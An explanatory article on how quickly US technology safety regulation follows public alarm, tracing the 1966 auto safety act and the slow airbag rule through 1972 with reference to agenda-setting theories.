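# How fast technology safety regulation moves once the public is paying attention: cars, drugs, aircraft and AI

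## The stages between public attention and a binding rule

Technology safety regulation consists of binding requirements that governments place on products such as cars, medicines, aircraft and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems to limit the harm they cause. In the United States, Congress usually passes a statute that sets an aim and assigns an agency to meet it, and the agency then writes the detailed rules that companies must obey.

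A law and the rules made under it can move at very different speeds. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous car design, and by September 1966 the United States had a federal auto safety law. Regulators first suggested an airbag rule under that law in 1969, but the requirement did not apply in full until 1998. Car safety regulation can therefore be said to take under a year or almost three decades, depending on whether one measures the time to pass the law or to put the airbag rule fully into effect.

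### Four intervals

The path from public alarm to an enforced rule has four parts.

1. Trigger to statute. The trigger is the event, publication or scandal after which an issue holds public and political attention. The interval ends when the law passes.
2. Statute to final rule. The agency works out what the law will require in practice and issues the rule in its final form.
3. Final rule to compliance date. Companies get some time, called lead time, to redesign products and refit factories before they have to obey.
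4. Compliance date to first enforcement. This lasts until the regulator first acts against a company for breaking the rule, for instance with a fine or a lawsuit.

The claim that a regulation "took ten months" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these stages it refers to. When the 1966 law passed, carmakers did not yet have to change how they built cars. Danger remains even after the compliance date, because a rule for new cars leaves the old ones on the road for years.

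Some cases skip a stage. Congress can write the duty and the date into the statute, which leaves the agency little to decide. In other cases, an older law already gives the agency the authority it needs, so Congress doesn't have to pass a new one. This second route is common. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), Congress sometimes orders a particular rule and sets a schedule, but agencies more often survey their own fields and choose their priorities.

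How long regulation appears to take also depends on the starting date. The Senate held hearings on an early version of the 1938 US drug safety law in December 1933. In the autumn of 1937 a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, and the law passed the following June. That was four and a half years after the hearings and about eight months after the deaths. Counting from the first evidence that unregulated medicines were dangerous would give a longer figure. That count measures how long the harm went on while somebody knew about it, and a count from the first hearing measures how long legislators worked on the problem. The triggering event, here the deaths, is the right starting point for measuring the effect of public attention, but it leaves out the earlier work and makes the law look quicker than it was.

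Triggers can also be hard to date. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, the political scientists Carpenter and Sin (2007) list several kinds of event that scholars have credited with new regulatory statutes. Some are works of journalism or research, like Nader's book, and some are sudden disasters, like the Union Carbide gas leak in Bhopal, India. Others build up slowly, like the thousands of birth defects that followed the use of the sedative thalidomide in the late 1950s, so their starting date is partly a matter of choice. Carpenter and Sin call it a "commonplace assertion" that regulation follows tragedy, and say only that Nader's book "purportedly" led to federal car safety rules. Their caution seems fair, because a law passed after a scandal may have had other causes, and a list of laws omits the scandals that no law followed.

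### How a US statute becomes a rule

Agencies can make law only under authority that Congress delegates to them. New Deal legislation in the 1930s, for example, gave agencies the job of regulating complex social and economic questions, which the Office of the Federal Register lists among the reasons the government set up a central system for publishing rules. Delegation saves Congress from settling details such as the strength of a seat anchor, but the argument over those details then starts again at the agency, often with the same opponents.

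An agency that wants more information before proposing a rule can publish an advance notice, which invites the public to help shape the proposal or argue against having a rule at all. It may also bring interested groups together to negotiate a draft. If the rule is "significant", because of its economic effects or the important policy issues it raises, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs can review it before the public sees it, and the agency has to estimate its costs and benefits and consider alternatives.

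The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment on it. The comment period is usually 30 to 60 days, though for complex rules it can run to 180 days or more, and the agency can extend or reopen it. If comments raise issues the agency had not considered, it may publish one or more further proposals.

After the comment period, an agency has to base its decision on the record, meaning the comments, data and expert opinion it has gathered, according to the Office of the Federal Register. It may not decide by counting the comments for and against, and it can drop the rule if the record contains persuasive criticism. If it goes ahead, the White House may review the draft again. In the final rule, the agency has to state the rule's legal basis and purpose, answer the major criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives.

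A final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a significant or major one, but the compliance date can be much later. Congress can void a new rule by passing a resolution of disapproval, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The agency then cannot reissue the rule in the same form without Congress's approval.

Court review is the last stage. A company or campaign group that objects to a rule can sue, and a federal court can set the rule aside if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step or gave inadequate reasons. The agency then has to return to an earlier stage or give up. Lawsuits can also speed up rulemaking, since a suit from people who want a rule may prompt an agency to start work on it.

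The usual comment period and the minimum delay before a final rule takes effect add up to between two and four months, a very small part of the total for a rule that takes ten years. The rest of the time goes into analysis, reviews, second and third proposals and litigation, or passes while the agency works on something else.

An agency can move faster by skipping the proposal if it has "good cause", which means that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Emergencies can qualify, as can cases where Congress has dictated the outcome and left the agency no discretion. The agency can then issue an interim final rule, which binds immediately, and take comments afterwards.

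### Standards, approvals, recalls and promises

The type of regulation also affects where the delay falls. A standard is a requirement that every product of a given kind must meet. A performance standard sets a result, such as the maximum force on a dummy's chest in a crash test, and leaves the design to the manufacturer. A design standard specifies the part itself. The agency must justify either kind before it becomes binding, and usually has to repeat the whole rulemaking process for each new standard.

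Premarket approval puts the burden on the company, which may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The United States regulates new medicines this way. Once such a system is running, the regulator doesn't need a new rule for each product, so much of the delay comes before a product is sold rather than before a rule is made. This protects the public sooner, but people who need a new medicine now have to wait for it.

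In a recall, the maker or the regulator finds a defect in a product that has already been sold, and the maker has to tell owners and put it right. A regulator with recall powers can act against a hazard that no standard covers without waiting for a new rule, but some buyers may already have been hurt.

Companies can also make voluntary commitments, on their own or at a government's request. These require no statute or rulemaking and can appear within weeks of a scandal. But a regulator cannot punish a company merely for breaking a promise that no law requires it to keep. Counting these commitments as regulation would make almost any government seem to regulate quickly.

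### What happens to attention

Rulemaking takes so long that the public has often lost interest before it ends. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an article about Americans' new interest in the environment, the economist Anthony Downs argued that this is normal. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than they are once the public is interested. In the second stage, often after dramatic events, the public becomes alarmed and euphorically confident that society can solve the problem soon. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart, others feel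 threatened or get bored, and a newer issue draws attention away. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs gave no durations for the stages and expected them to vary from issue to issue, so his theory predicts the order of events but not how many months a law will take. The order still matters for speed, because a legislator's best chance comes in the second stage, before the costs are plain. If Congress passes a broad statute then, the agency has to settle the costs later, when the companies are paying close attention and the public is not. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) later found that organisational activity in government peaked during public concern or just after it.

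Downs thought some gains outlast the decline in attention. The institutions and programmes that people create during the excitement "almost always persist", he wrote, and a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort on average than one that has not. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a "War on Poverty" agency that was still operating in 1972 although poverty had faded as a public issue. The example is weaker now because Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start, survived.

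Downs also thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems hurt a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Product safety fits the first two conditions rather well, since few buyers are harmed in a given year and all of them enjoy the lower price. How well it fits the third varies, because every air crash makes the news but most ordinary road deaths do not.

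The political scientist John Kingdon put less weight on the public's mood and more on timing. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes three streams that flow through government more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as theirs to fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, interest-group pressure and the national mood. Occasionally the three come together and open a policy window, which lets an advocate, or "policy entrepreneur" in Kingdon's term, push a proposal through. The window is short, and those who miss it "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (Kingdon, quoted in the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*).

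On this account, the speed of a law depends heavily on work done before the trigger. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that once attention suddenly turns to a problem, it is too late to start devising a solution. A statute that passes within months of a scandal may well have been drafted before it. The window for action can also close for reasons other than fading interest. A summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, mentions a problem that seems to have been fixed, a crisis that passes, a change of key personnel and the failure of any single alternative to emerge. A convincing voluntary commitment may be enough to make a problem seem fixed and close the window, which is a difficulty for anyone who welcomes such commitments as a step towards law.

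Kingdon's theory is about how issues reach the agenda, but many that do never become law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews attempts to extend the theory to cover adoption. In one of them, Herweg and colleagues divide Kingdon's policy window into an agenda window, when a problem becomes linked to a proposal, and a decision window, when the proposal has to get past vetoes and party discipline and win enough votes. A burst of public attention may open the agenda window but do little to get the proposal adopted.

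The kind of public concern may matter too. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention overall. The effect held for AI's economic side but not for its ethical implications, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that draw the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem and often lead them to press for solutions. Because such an event reaches everyone at once, it can shorten the period in which only experts are worried. Yet Birkland found that it does not automatically open a policy window. According to Signé's summary of his work, the effect depends on whether the public was already interested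 in the field, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Two equally deadly accidents can therefore lead to very different laws, or only one may lead to a law at all. Bhopal fully fits the definition of a focusing event, but Nader's book revealed a harm that had been going on for decades, and thalidomide's victims appeared over several years.

Organised groups matter even more once news coverage has moved on. According to the textbook chapter, public interest generally fades within a month of a mass shooting, so activists plan ways to keep up the pressure. Many comment periods last longer than a month. The groups' task changes in rulemaking because an agency cannot decide by counting supporters. A thousand angry letters may carry less weight than one good set of crash data, and the companies that will have to obey the rule usually have the data.

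## The 1966 United States auto safety law

Much of the crash data behind the 1966 law came from people outside the car companies who wanted to know why some crash victims survive. One of them, Hugh DeHaven, had survived a plane crash in the First World War. In 1942 he reported that the human body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across the body rather than along it, and argued that aircraft and car designers could save lives by softening impacts and spreading the load. His paper led to a wartime research project on crash injuries at Cornell's medical school. The project continued after the war with private funding and helped the Indiana State Police collect accident data. By 1952 the researchers knew that most fatal rural crashes involved ejection from the car, and that those who died inside it had mostly hit a door, the steering assembly or the windscreen.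 John Stapp, an Air Force medical researcher, showed in laboratory tests on animals and humans that a body can survive a very sudden stop if the force is properly dispersed.

Albaum (2005) tells this story at length in *Safety Sells*. Martin Albaum was an insurance executive who sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a leading advocate of airbags, and he says he is not neutral. But he takes most of his evidence for these years from hearing transcripts, medical journals and newspapers.

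The usual view at the time was that drivers caused accidents and that cars were as safe as their makers could build them. Crash researchers mostly accepted that drivers caused accidents, but they studied the causes of injuries separately. William Haddon, a public health physician in New York State, and his colleague James Goddard wrote that injuries occur only in a "second collision", when the occupant hits the inside of the car. On this view, a carmaker can prevent a death by changing the dashboard, even if nobody drives better. They also applied the public health principle that protection works best when people don't have to do anything to get it, which later became the main argument for airbags.

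Doctors asked for federal regulation long before Congress seriously considered it. In February 1955 the regents of the American College of Surgeons called on manufacturers to fit stronger doors and seats, energy-absorbing interiors and adequate safety belts. That winter the American Medical Association's delegates went further and urged the president to seek a law creating a national body to "approve and regulate automobile construction".

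One congressman, Alabama Democrat Kenneth Roberts, got the House to approve hearings on traffic safety in 1956. The first witness, Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, described three possible approaches: voluntary action by the industry with immunity from antitrust law, industry standards issued by a public body such as Cornell, and national standards with legal force. The press paid little attention. Ten years later, the carmakers offered Congress something close to Douglas's voluntary option, but Congress chose national standards with legal force.

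### "Safety does not sell"

Ford meanwhile built its 1956 advertising around safety. That year's models had a deep-dish steering wheel assembly and safety door latches, with seat belts and padded dashboards as options. Ford's own survey found that 60 per cent of the public had heard and understood the message, and orders for belts far exceeded its plans. But Chevrolet sold many more cars than Ford early in the model year, and Ford quietly switched to other themes. Many in the industry concluded that safety does not sell. A decade later Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice-president, was still saying "Styling sells cars and safety does not", according to Time's 1966 essay *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*.

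The evidence for the belief that safety didn't sell was thin. Nader later pointed out in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that Chevrolet had outsold Ford in other years too, and that the 1956 Ford had hardly changed since 1955 while its rivals had. Some Ford executives thought sales would have been even lower without the safety campaign. Sales from one model year at one company can't show which explanation is right. The belief still affected the timing of regulation, because companies that expected no reward for safer cars had little reason to build them unless forced to.

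State legislatures acted first. After New York passed a seat belt law sponsored by State Senator Edward Speno, the major manufacturers announced in 1961 that all their 1962 models would have anchorages for lap belts. They later promised front lap belts as standard equipment from January 1964. A single large state could thus change cars nationwide within a few years, because no manufacturer wanted to build a separate New York model. This also gave the industry a reason to prefer one federal rule if it could not avoid rules.

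### The purchasing standards

Roberts's most useful achievement was a modest bill that required the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, to specify safety features for the vehicles it bought. The industry and the Eisenhower administration called this unnecessary. The House passed the bill repeatedly from 1959, but it stalled in the Senate until 1964, when Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington agreed to move it out of his Commerce Committee in return for Roberts's help with a bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. President Lyndon Johnson signed it on 30 August 1964. That November, Roberts was one of five Alabama Democrats who lost their House seats because of Barry Goldwater's popularity in the Deep South.

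The GSA had a year to write its standards and took ten months. On 30 June 1965 it published a list of 17 requirements for 1967 models, which the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) reproduces in full. Several dealt with the second collision:

- anchorages for seats and seat belts
- padded dashboards and visors, with recessed instruments
- steering wheels and columns that absorb impact
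- stronger door latches and hinges
- safety glass

Others were meant to prevent crashes, such as dual braking systems, better tyres, hazard flashers and a standard order of gears for automatic transmissions. One, exhaust emission control, was unrelated to crashes.

In Nader's account, the agency began sincerely but then gave in to the industry. It consulted a committee of industry representatives, who argued for limiting the list to optional features already on sale. In January 1965 it published preliminary standards that its staff expected to toughen, but it issued weaker ones after company engineers commented on the final draft. Nader was not a neutral source, but Time also reported that the manufacturers' association had got the list softened.

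The GSA bought about 60,000 cars a year, a tiny share of the market, and the makers could leave the features off cars sold to anyone else. Even so, according to Time, they adopted about half a dozen of the 17 features. By the summer of 1965, the list had also given the government a published set of vehicle safety specifications that the manufacturers had already examined and at least grudgingly accepted.

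### Deaths and public opinion

Road deaths were rising quickly by then. The Federal Highway Administration gives about 38,000 deaths for 1961, 43,600 for 1963, 47,700 for 1964 and more than 49,000 for 1965, so they rose by over a quarter in four years. Albaum puts the figure for 1966 at 53,000. People were driving more, but deaths per 100 million vehicle miles also rose, from 5.2 in 1961 to 5.6 in 1964.

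Deaths per mile driven had more than halved since 1940, and the National Safety Council, a private body that campaigned for careful driving, used this rate as its measure of progress. Nader objected that annual deaths per 100,000 people had barely fallen, from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. Both comparisons were accurate, because an increase in driving had offset most of the drop in deaths per mile.

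Public interest was growing well before Nader's book. In January 1962, Sports Illustrated's *The Safety Enigma* opened by claiming that more Americans than ever were "saying and doing" something about traffic accidents. A contemporary essay in The New York Review of Books described the revolt against the carmakers as having built up over a long time, and dated the first public criticism to John Keats's 1958 book *The Insolent Chariots*.

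Opinion polls give only a rough idea of how far the public had moved. In April 1965 Gallup asked whether a law should require new cars to have safety belts. Fifty-five per cent said yes, 15 per cent said no and 29 per cent had no opinion. In April 1966 it asked who should set higher safety standards for future cars. Twelve per cent chose the federal government, 29 per cent the industry and 55 per cent both, and only 4 per cent had no opinion.

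The fall in "no opinion" from 29 to 4 per cent may not be an effect of the year's publicity, because the two polls asked about different things. The 1965 question concerned a particular device, and the 1966 question concerned who should set standards. Albaum notes the drop, but also that the 1966 question did not let people answer that new standards were unnecessary or that the states should set them. The polls do show that a majority favoured a belt law seven months before Nader's book appeared, and that in the month after the General Motors scandal two-thirds wanted the federal government to have at least a share in setting standards. Neither poll measured how much people cared.

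### From the first hearing to the signature

Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat known for campaigning against speeding as governor, opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety on 22 March 1965. His subcommittee held 11 hearings over the following year and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*. In July 1965, Senator Robert Kennedy asked the chairman and the president of General Motors (GM) how much the company had spent on safety research in 1964 and how much profit it had made. Their first answers were $1.2 million and $1.7 billion. GM later insisted the research figure should have been $193 million, but television had already shown the two men struggling with the question.

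Nader had already written about unsafe car design for *The Nation* in 1959. In 1964 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor who had published his own attack on the carmakers, hired him as a part-time consultant at $50 a day. Nader also advised Ribicoff's staff without pay. *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on 30 November 1965. In the opening chapter, Nader argued that GM's Chevrolet Corvair tended to go out of control and roll over. In the rest of the book, he attacked the wider industry and the safety organisations that he thought helped it by blaming drivers. Accounts of the book's reception differ. Albaum says it was widely reviewed and sold well, the Levin Center says it met with "little fanfare", and Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, says it sold steadily but not spectacularly until the following March.

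Johnson indicated in his State of the Union address in January 1966 that he would propose a highway safety law, and on 2 March he sent Congress the details. His bill was weak on cars, because the Secretary of Commerce could impose mandatory standards only after two years, and only if he found voluntary ones inadequate. *Transportation* (1966), the president's message as printed in the Congressional Record, confirms the two-year wait. The Levin Center says instead that Johnson proposed a bill in 1965 to authorise standards "within six years", but six years was the length of the $700 million spending programme he requested for highway safety as a whole.

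In the same weeks, news broke that GM had been investigating Nader. Shortly before the book appeared, the company had hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives. GM wanted to know whether Nader had a financial stake in the many lawsuits over the Corvair, but the detectives also asked his friends and relatives about his politics, his private life and his attitude to Jews. In February 1966 two men followed him into a Senate office building. Ribicoff's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed," when he heard about it.

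Newspapers and magazines reported the investigation in early March, and on 9 March GM admitted to a "routine investigation" but denied any harassment. Ribicoff summoned GM's president, James Roche, to a televised hearing on 22 March. Roche said he had not known of the investigation while it was under way, took responsibility for it and apologised to Nader and the subcommittee. Nader's book then became a bestseller. A week after the hearing, the Senate passed a separate bill on tyre safety by 79 votes to 0, according to *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 287* in Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls.

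The manufacturers had responded to Johnson's bill with a plan for voluntary standards, which they would draw up under an antitrust exemption and coordinate through a commission of the states. The Justice Department told Magnuson's committee that the plan had at least six basic shortcomings, including that it would leave the timing of new safety devices largely to the industry. In April the Automobile Manufacturers Association dropped its opposition to a federal law, and its negotiator, the Washington lawyer Lloyd Cutler, turned to negotiating the details. In September, Time wrote that the companies had changed their position only after finding that they were losing.

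Ribicoff complained that the administration's bill made safety standards discretionary. The Commerce Committee made them mandatory, with interim standards due by 31 January 1967 and revised ones a year later. The Senate passed the stronger bill by 76 votes to 0 (confirmed in Voteview) on 24 June, after six hours' debate on it and a companion bill about state highway programmes. The House added provisions, including standards for used cars.

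Sources disagree about the House vote partly because the House voted twice. It first passed its own version on 17 August, by 371 to 0 according to the University of Delaware's history of the bill. Weingroff prints 317 to 0, which looks like a transposition of digits. On 31 August the House approved the final text negotiated between the two chambers, by 365 to 0. Voteview's *89th Congress > House > Vote 320* records this second vote, and the Levin Center reports it as House passage. Johnson signed the bill on 9 September 1966.

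### What the industry gained

The trade paper *Automotive News* ran the headline "Tough safety law strips auto industry of freedom", but John Bugas, the Ford vice-president who had spoken for the manufacturers at the hearings, called the law constructive.

Automakers gained preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, once a federal standard is in effect, no state may have a different one for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. A state can demand more only of the vehicles it buys for itself. This ended the risk that other states would follow New York and leave automakers with as many as fifty different sets of standards, a prospect Johnson called unthinkable when he met a delegation of governors. But under the act, meeting a federal standard did not exempt a company from common-law liability, so the Corvair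 lawsuits could continue. In the week Johnson signed the act, GM lost one of them for the first time, with 133 still pending.

Congress also required every standard to be "practicable". The House committee said this meant considering available technology and economic factors. The Senate committee wanted safety to be the overriding consideration, though it too expected the Secretary to weigh cost, feasibility and lead time. The two explanations differ somewhat in emphasis, and a company resisting a costly rule could quote the House's version to the agency. Anyone whom a standard would harm had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

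The act also called for performance standards rather than design standards. The industry had asked for this since at least 1959, but many of its critics wanted it too, so it was only a small concession. William Stieglitz, an independent safety engineer who had worked on New York State's plans for a safe car, told the House committee that standards should set safety objectives and let designers decide how to meet them. Performance standards let companies compete to find the cheapest or best way to comply. They also make more work for the regulator, who has to devise a test for each result.

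Criminal penalties were the only contentious issue to reach a floor vote, and both chambers rejected them. The act instead set a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series. GM made that much profit in about two hours in 1964, based on the profit figure its executives gave Kennedy. A fine of that size could not deter a large manufacturer by itself. The government had a stronger option in seeking a court order to stop the sale of cars that failed a standard, since halting sales of a model would cost its maker far more than $400,000.

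### The first standards

Johnson named Haddon to run the new safety agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) after several reorganisations. Haddon had 144 days from the signing of the law to issue the first standards, and Congress had not exempted him from the usual administrative procedure. He met the deadline of 31 January 1967, with standards for 1968 models.

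He could do so because Congress had decided most of the content in advance. The act required the Secretary to base the initial standards on "existing safety standards", and the GSA's list was the obvious candidate. Magnuson and Ribicoff had proposed using it even before the hearings on Johnson's bill. The agency therefore did not have to spend months deciding which hazards to tackle or finding out whether a device would work. The manufacturers couldn't easily argue that the features were impossible, because they had already agreed to supply them on government cars.

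Some work remained, because the Senate committee described the GSA's specifications as primarily design standards and expected the new ones to specify performance. A buyer can order a padded dashboard, but a performance standard has to define how much protection the padding must give and how to measure it. The protections that followed from the law still closely resembled the GSA's list. The Levin Center mentions dual brakes, door latches, collapsible steering columns, protective dashboards and shatterproof windscreens, which all have counterparts among the 17 items on that list. The first federal standards went further on seat belts, requiring the belts themselves where the GSA had asked only for anchorages.

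Nader and Stieglitz both called the first standards too weak. In his book, Nader had criticised the GSA's list as an endorsement of safety devices that the companies already offered. He thought the agency had taken a "gadget" approach, adding parts to a car without changing its basic structure, when redesigning that structure to protect people in a crash would achieve more. The rules adapted from the list had the same weakness. They also fell short of what Stieglitz had recommended to Congress, since a regulator who starts from existing devices is likely to require only the performance those devices already achieve.

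The criticism seems right about the standards but somewhat harsh on Haddon, who had less than five months and had been told by Congress to use existing standards. Congress meant the initial standards to be provisional, with new and revised ones due by 31 January 1968. The first set was quick and weak, but it brought every new car up to a common minimum. The risk was that the agency would have to issue the later, tougher rules without a scandal to help it.

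### How long it took

The table measures both intervals from six starting dates.

| Starting date | To signature (9 September 1966) | To first standards (31 January 1967) |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association asks for a national regulator (December 1955) | 10 years 9 months | 11 years 2 months |
| Johnson signs the law on government cars (30 August 1964) | 2 years | 2 years 5 months |
| Ribicoff opens his hearings (22 March 1965) | 17½ months | 22 months |
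| Nader's book appears (30 November 1965) | 9 months | 14 months |
| Johnson sends his bill to Congress (2 March 1966) | 6 months | 11 months |
| GM's president apologises (22 March 1966) | 5½ months | 10 months |

Nader's book is usually treated as the trigger, but there is a good case for the GM hearing on 22 March, which made the book a bestseller and came only a few weeks before the industry's retreat. Counting from the hearing gives the shortest time to a statute but leaves out the most earlier work, since Ribicoff had by then been holding hearings for a year and the president's bill was already before Congress. The 17½ months from Ribicoff's first hearing is probably the fairest measure of how long a legislature needs once it has started serious work.

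The first mandatory standards were issued just under five months after the statute passed, which was unusually fast, but the GSA had already spent ten months on its list. If Congress had instead passed Johnson's original bill on the same day, and its two-year trial of voluntary standards had begun then, the first mandatory standards could not have appeared before September 1968, about nineteen months later than they did.

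The act required each standard to take effect between 180 days and one year after it was issued, unless the Secretary found good cause for another date. Standards issued on 31 January 1967 therefore had to take effect between the end of July 1967 and the end of January 1968, unless that exception applied. This meant new cars had to meet federal safety standards within about 26 months of the publication of Nader's book. Congress also wanted standards for used cars, but gave the Secretary up to a year to study the subject and another year to issue them.

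### Nader and the earlier work

Many people at the time gave Nader most of the credit for the law. The *Washington Post* reported after the signing that he was generally credited with arousing public demand for safer cars, and another *Post* article described the bill as a vehicle "with Ralph Nader under the hood". The historian Lizabeth Cohen traces the consumer activism of the following years to his fight with GM, according to Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* (2021).

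Some federal traffic safety law was likely in 1966 even if Nader had written nothing, because deaths were approaching 50,000 a year and Democrats had large majorities in Congress. Johnson had asked his Commerce Secretary for a programme of federal action in March 1965, eight months before Nader's book came out. Ribicoff had been interested in traffic safety since his years as governor, and he opened the hearings partly because of a review of a research collection that Haddon had edited. Nader took his theory of injury from DeHaven, Stapp, the Cornell researchers and Haddon, as he acknowledged in a chapter on the second collision, and Roberts's law provided the model for the first standards.

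It might well have been Johnson's version, though. Nader's testimony and GM's response to him most clearly affected the industry, which was still pressing for voluntary standards in March but had given up by the end of April. Their effect on Congress is harder to judge. Magnuson and Ribicoff had declared for mandatory interim standards before the bill's hearings began, which suggests that the bill would have grown stronger anyway. But if the industry had kept fighting, it might have stopped the two senators, as it had held up Roberts's much smaller bill in the Senate for five years. GM also deserves part of the credit, because its detectives turned an argument about steering columns into a story about a large company spying on a critic, which Nader could not have planned.

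At the signing ceremony, Johnson gave the credit to the politicians, singling out Magnuson and Harley Staggers, the chairmen of the two committees that had handled the bill. Nader sat near the back, and according to the *New York Times* the president shook his hand without any sign of recognising him.

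## The seat belt interlock and the airbag rule, 1969 to 1998

The first federal car standards required manufacturers to fit seat belts, but most people did not fasten them. In 1969 NHTSA proposed extending Standard 208, the occupant crash protection standard that contained the belt requirement, to "passive restraints", devices that protect people automatically. No scandal or disaster prompted this proposal. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars and light trucks until 1998.

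### Belts against airbags

Reviewing the new rule for a federal appeals court, Judge John Peck (1972) wrote in *Chrysler Corporation, Petitioner, v. Department of Transportation et al* that about 20 to 30 per cent of people used lap belts, and 1 to 5 per cent used lap and shoulder belts together. Both sides in the case accepted that belts worked when people wore them. Volvo had studied 28,000 crashes in Sweden and found no deaths below 60 miles per hour among people wearing both belts. According to Albaum, unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12 miles per hour.

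Ford had found by 1957 that an airbag had to fill within about 40 milliseconds, the time between the start of a crash and the occupant hitting the interior. A sensor detects the sudden deceleration and sets off a charge of gas, which inflates the bag and then escapes, all in under half a second. The bag spreads the force over most of the body and lets a person slow down over two or three feet. Belts concentrate the force on a narrow strip of the body, but they protect better when a car rolls over or hits several things in a row.

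The choice between belts and airbags depended on how many people would wear belts. In 1973 GM published a study in which four of its engineers judged what would have happened in 706 fatal crashes with different equipment. They concluded that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 per cent of those killed if all had worn them, and that airbags alone would have saved 18 per cent. On those figures, belts save more lives than airbags only if more than about 58 per cent of people wear them. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that campaigned for airbags, objected that the method was unproven and that the sample contained too many severe single-car crashes. But even on GM's figures, airbags would have saved more lives than belts at the rate of belt use at the time.

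Carmakers replied that the government should get more people to wear belts. The Australian state of Victoria passed a law in December 1970 that made wearing them compulsory. Belt use rose to 75 per cent in the state's metropolitan areas, where deaths of car occupants over nine months were 24 per cent lower than a year earlier. Douglas Toms, who then ran NHTSA, didn't think Congress or any state legislature would pass such a law. At least twelve legislatures had considered one by the end of the 1972 season, and none had passed one.

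### Requiring a device that nobody sold

In its advance notice of July 1969, NHTSA described the airbag as "now in its final development stages" and suggested an optimistic deadline of January 1972. The year before, a spokesman for the leading developer, the parts supplier Eaton, Yale and Towne, hoped to have a system ready in three or four years, while a Ford spokesman thought ten years more likely. At a public meeting in August 1969, Ford's chief body engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag, but it didn't inflate when he pressed the button. More seriously, GM reported that in one of its tests an inflating bag had thrown back a dummy representing a six-year-old child with lethal force.

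A regulator can require a technology that is not yet on sale by issuing a performance standard with a future date. Standard 208 limited the forces on a dummy in a 30 mile per hour crash. Carmakers told Peck's court that the 1966 act allowed only standards that existing devices could meet. Peck disagreed, because the agency could then not require an improvement until manufacturers had made it, and Congress had passed the act to end that situation.

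He did set limits on the agency. It could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, and if a device still needed work as the deadline approached, it should consider changing the date or even dropping the project. These limits seem reasonable, but they also meant a company could hope to get any deadline reopened by arguing that it wasn't ready.

In May 1970 NHTSA formally proposed requiring automatic protection from January 1973 and called any avoidable delay "unconscionable". GM offered to make airbags standard on its 1975 models, which would go on sale in the autumn of 1974, and Chrysler said it could comply by 1975. Two of the three largest American carmakers had therefore given dates only about two years later than the agency's. The final rule of November 1970 moved the date for front seats to July 1973, and a revision in March 1971 moved it to August, when factories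 changed over to new models.

### The White House and the interlock

On 27 April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford met President Richard Nixon and complained about the cost of pollution and safety rules, including the airbag rules. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to order the Transportation Secretary, John Volpe, to stop the airbag regulations. Volpe objected strongly and wrote to Nixon asking him to change his mind. A White House memo from that August largely confirms Ehrlichman's account.

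In October 1971 NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline by two years, to August 1975. In the meantime manufacturers could fit belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. NHTSA had rejected interlocks a year earlier as inconvenient and possibly unsafe, and it now cited no research on whether they worked, because none existed. Ford had promoted the interlock more than any other American manufacturer. Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House had suggested the interlock.

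### The dummy in the Chrysler case

Nearly all the large manufacturers except GM asked the appeals court to overturn the rule. In December 1972 the court upheld most of it, including the choice of passive restraints over belts. But the 1966 act required standards to be "stated in objective terms", and the judges found, by two votes to one, that the crash test was not objective.

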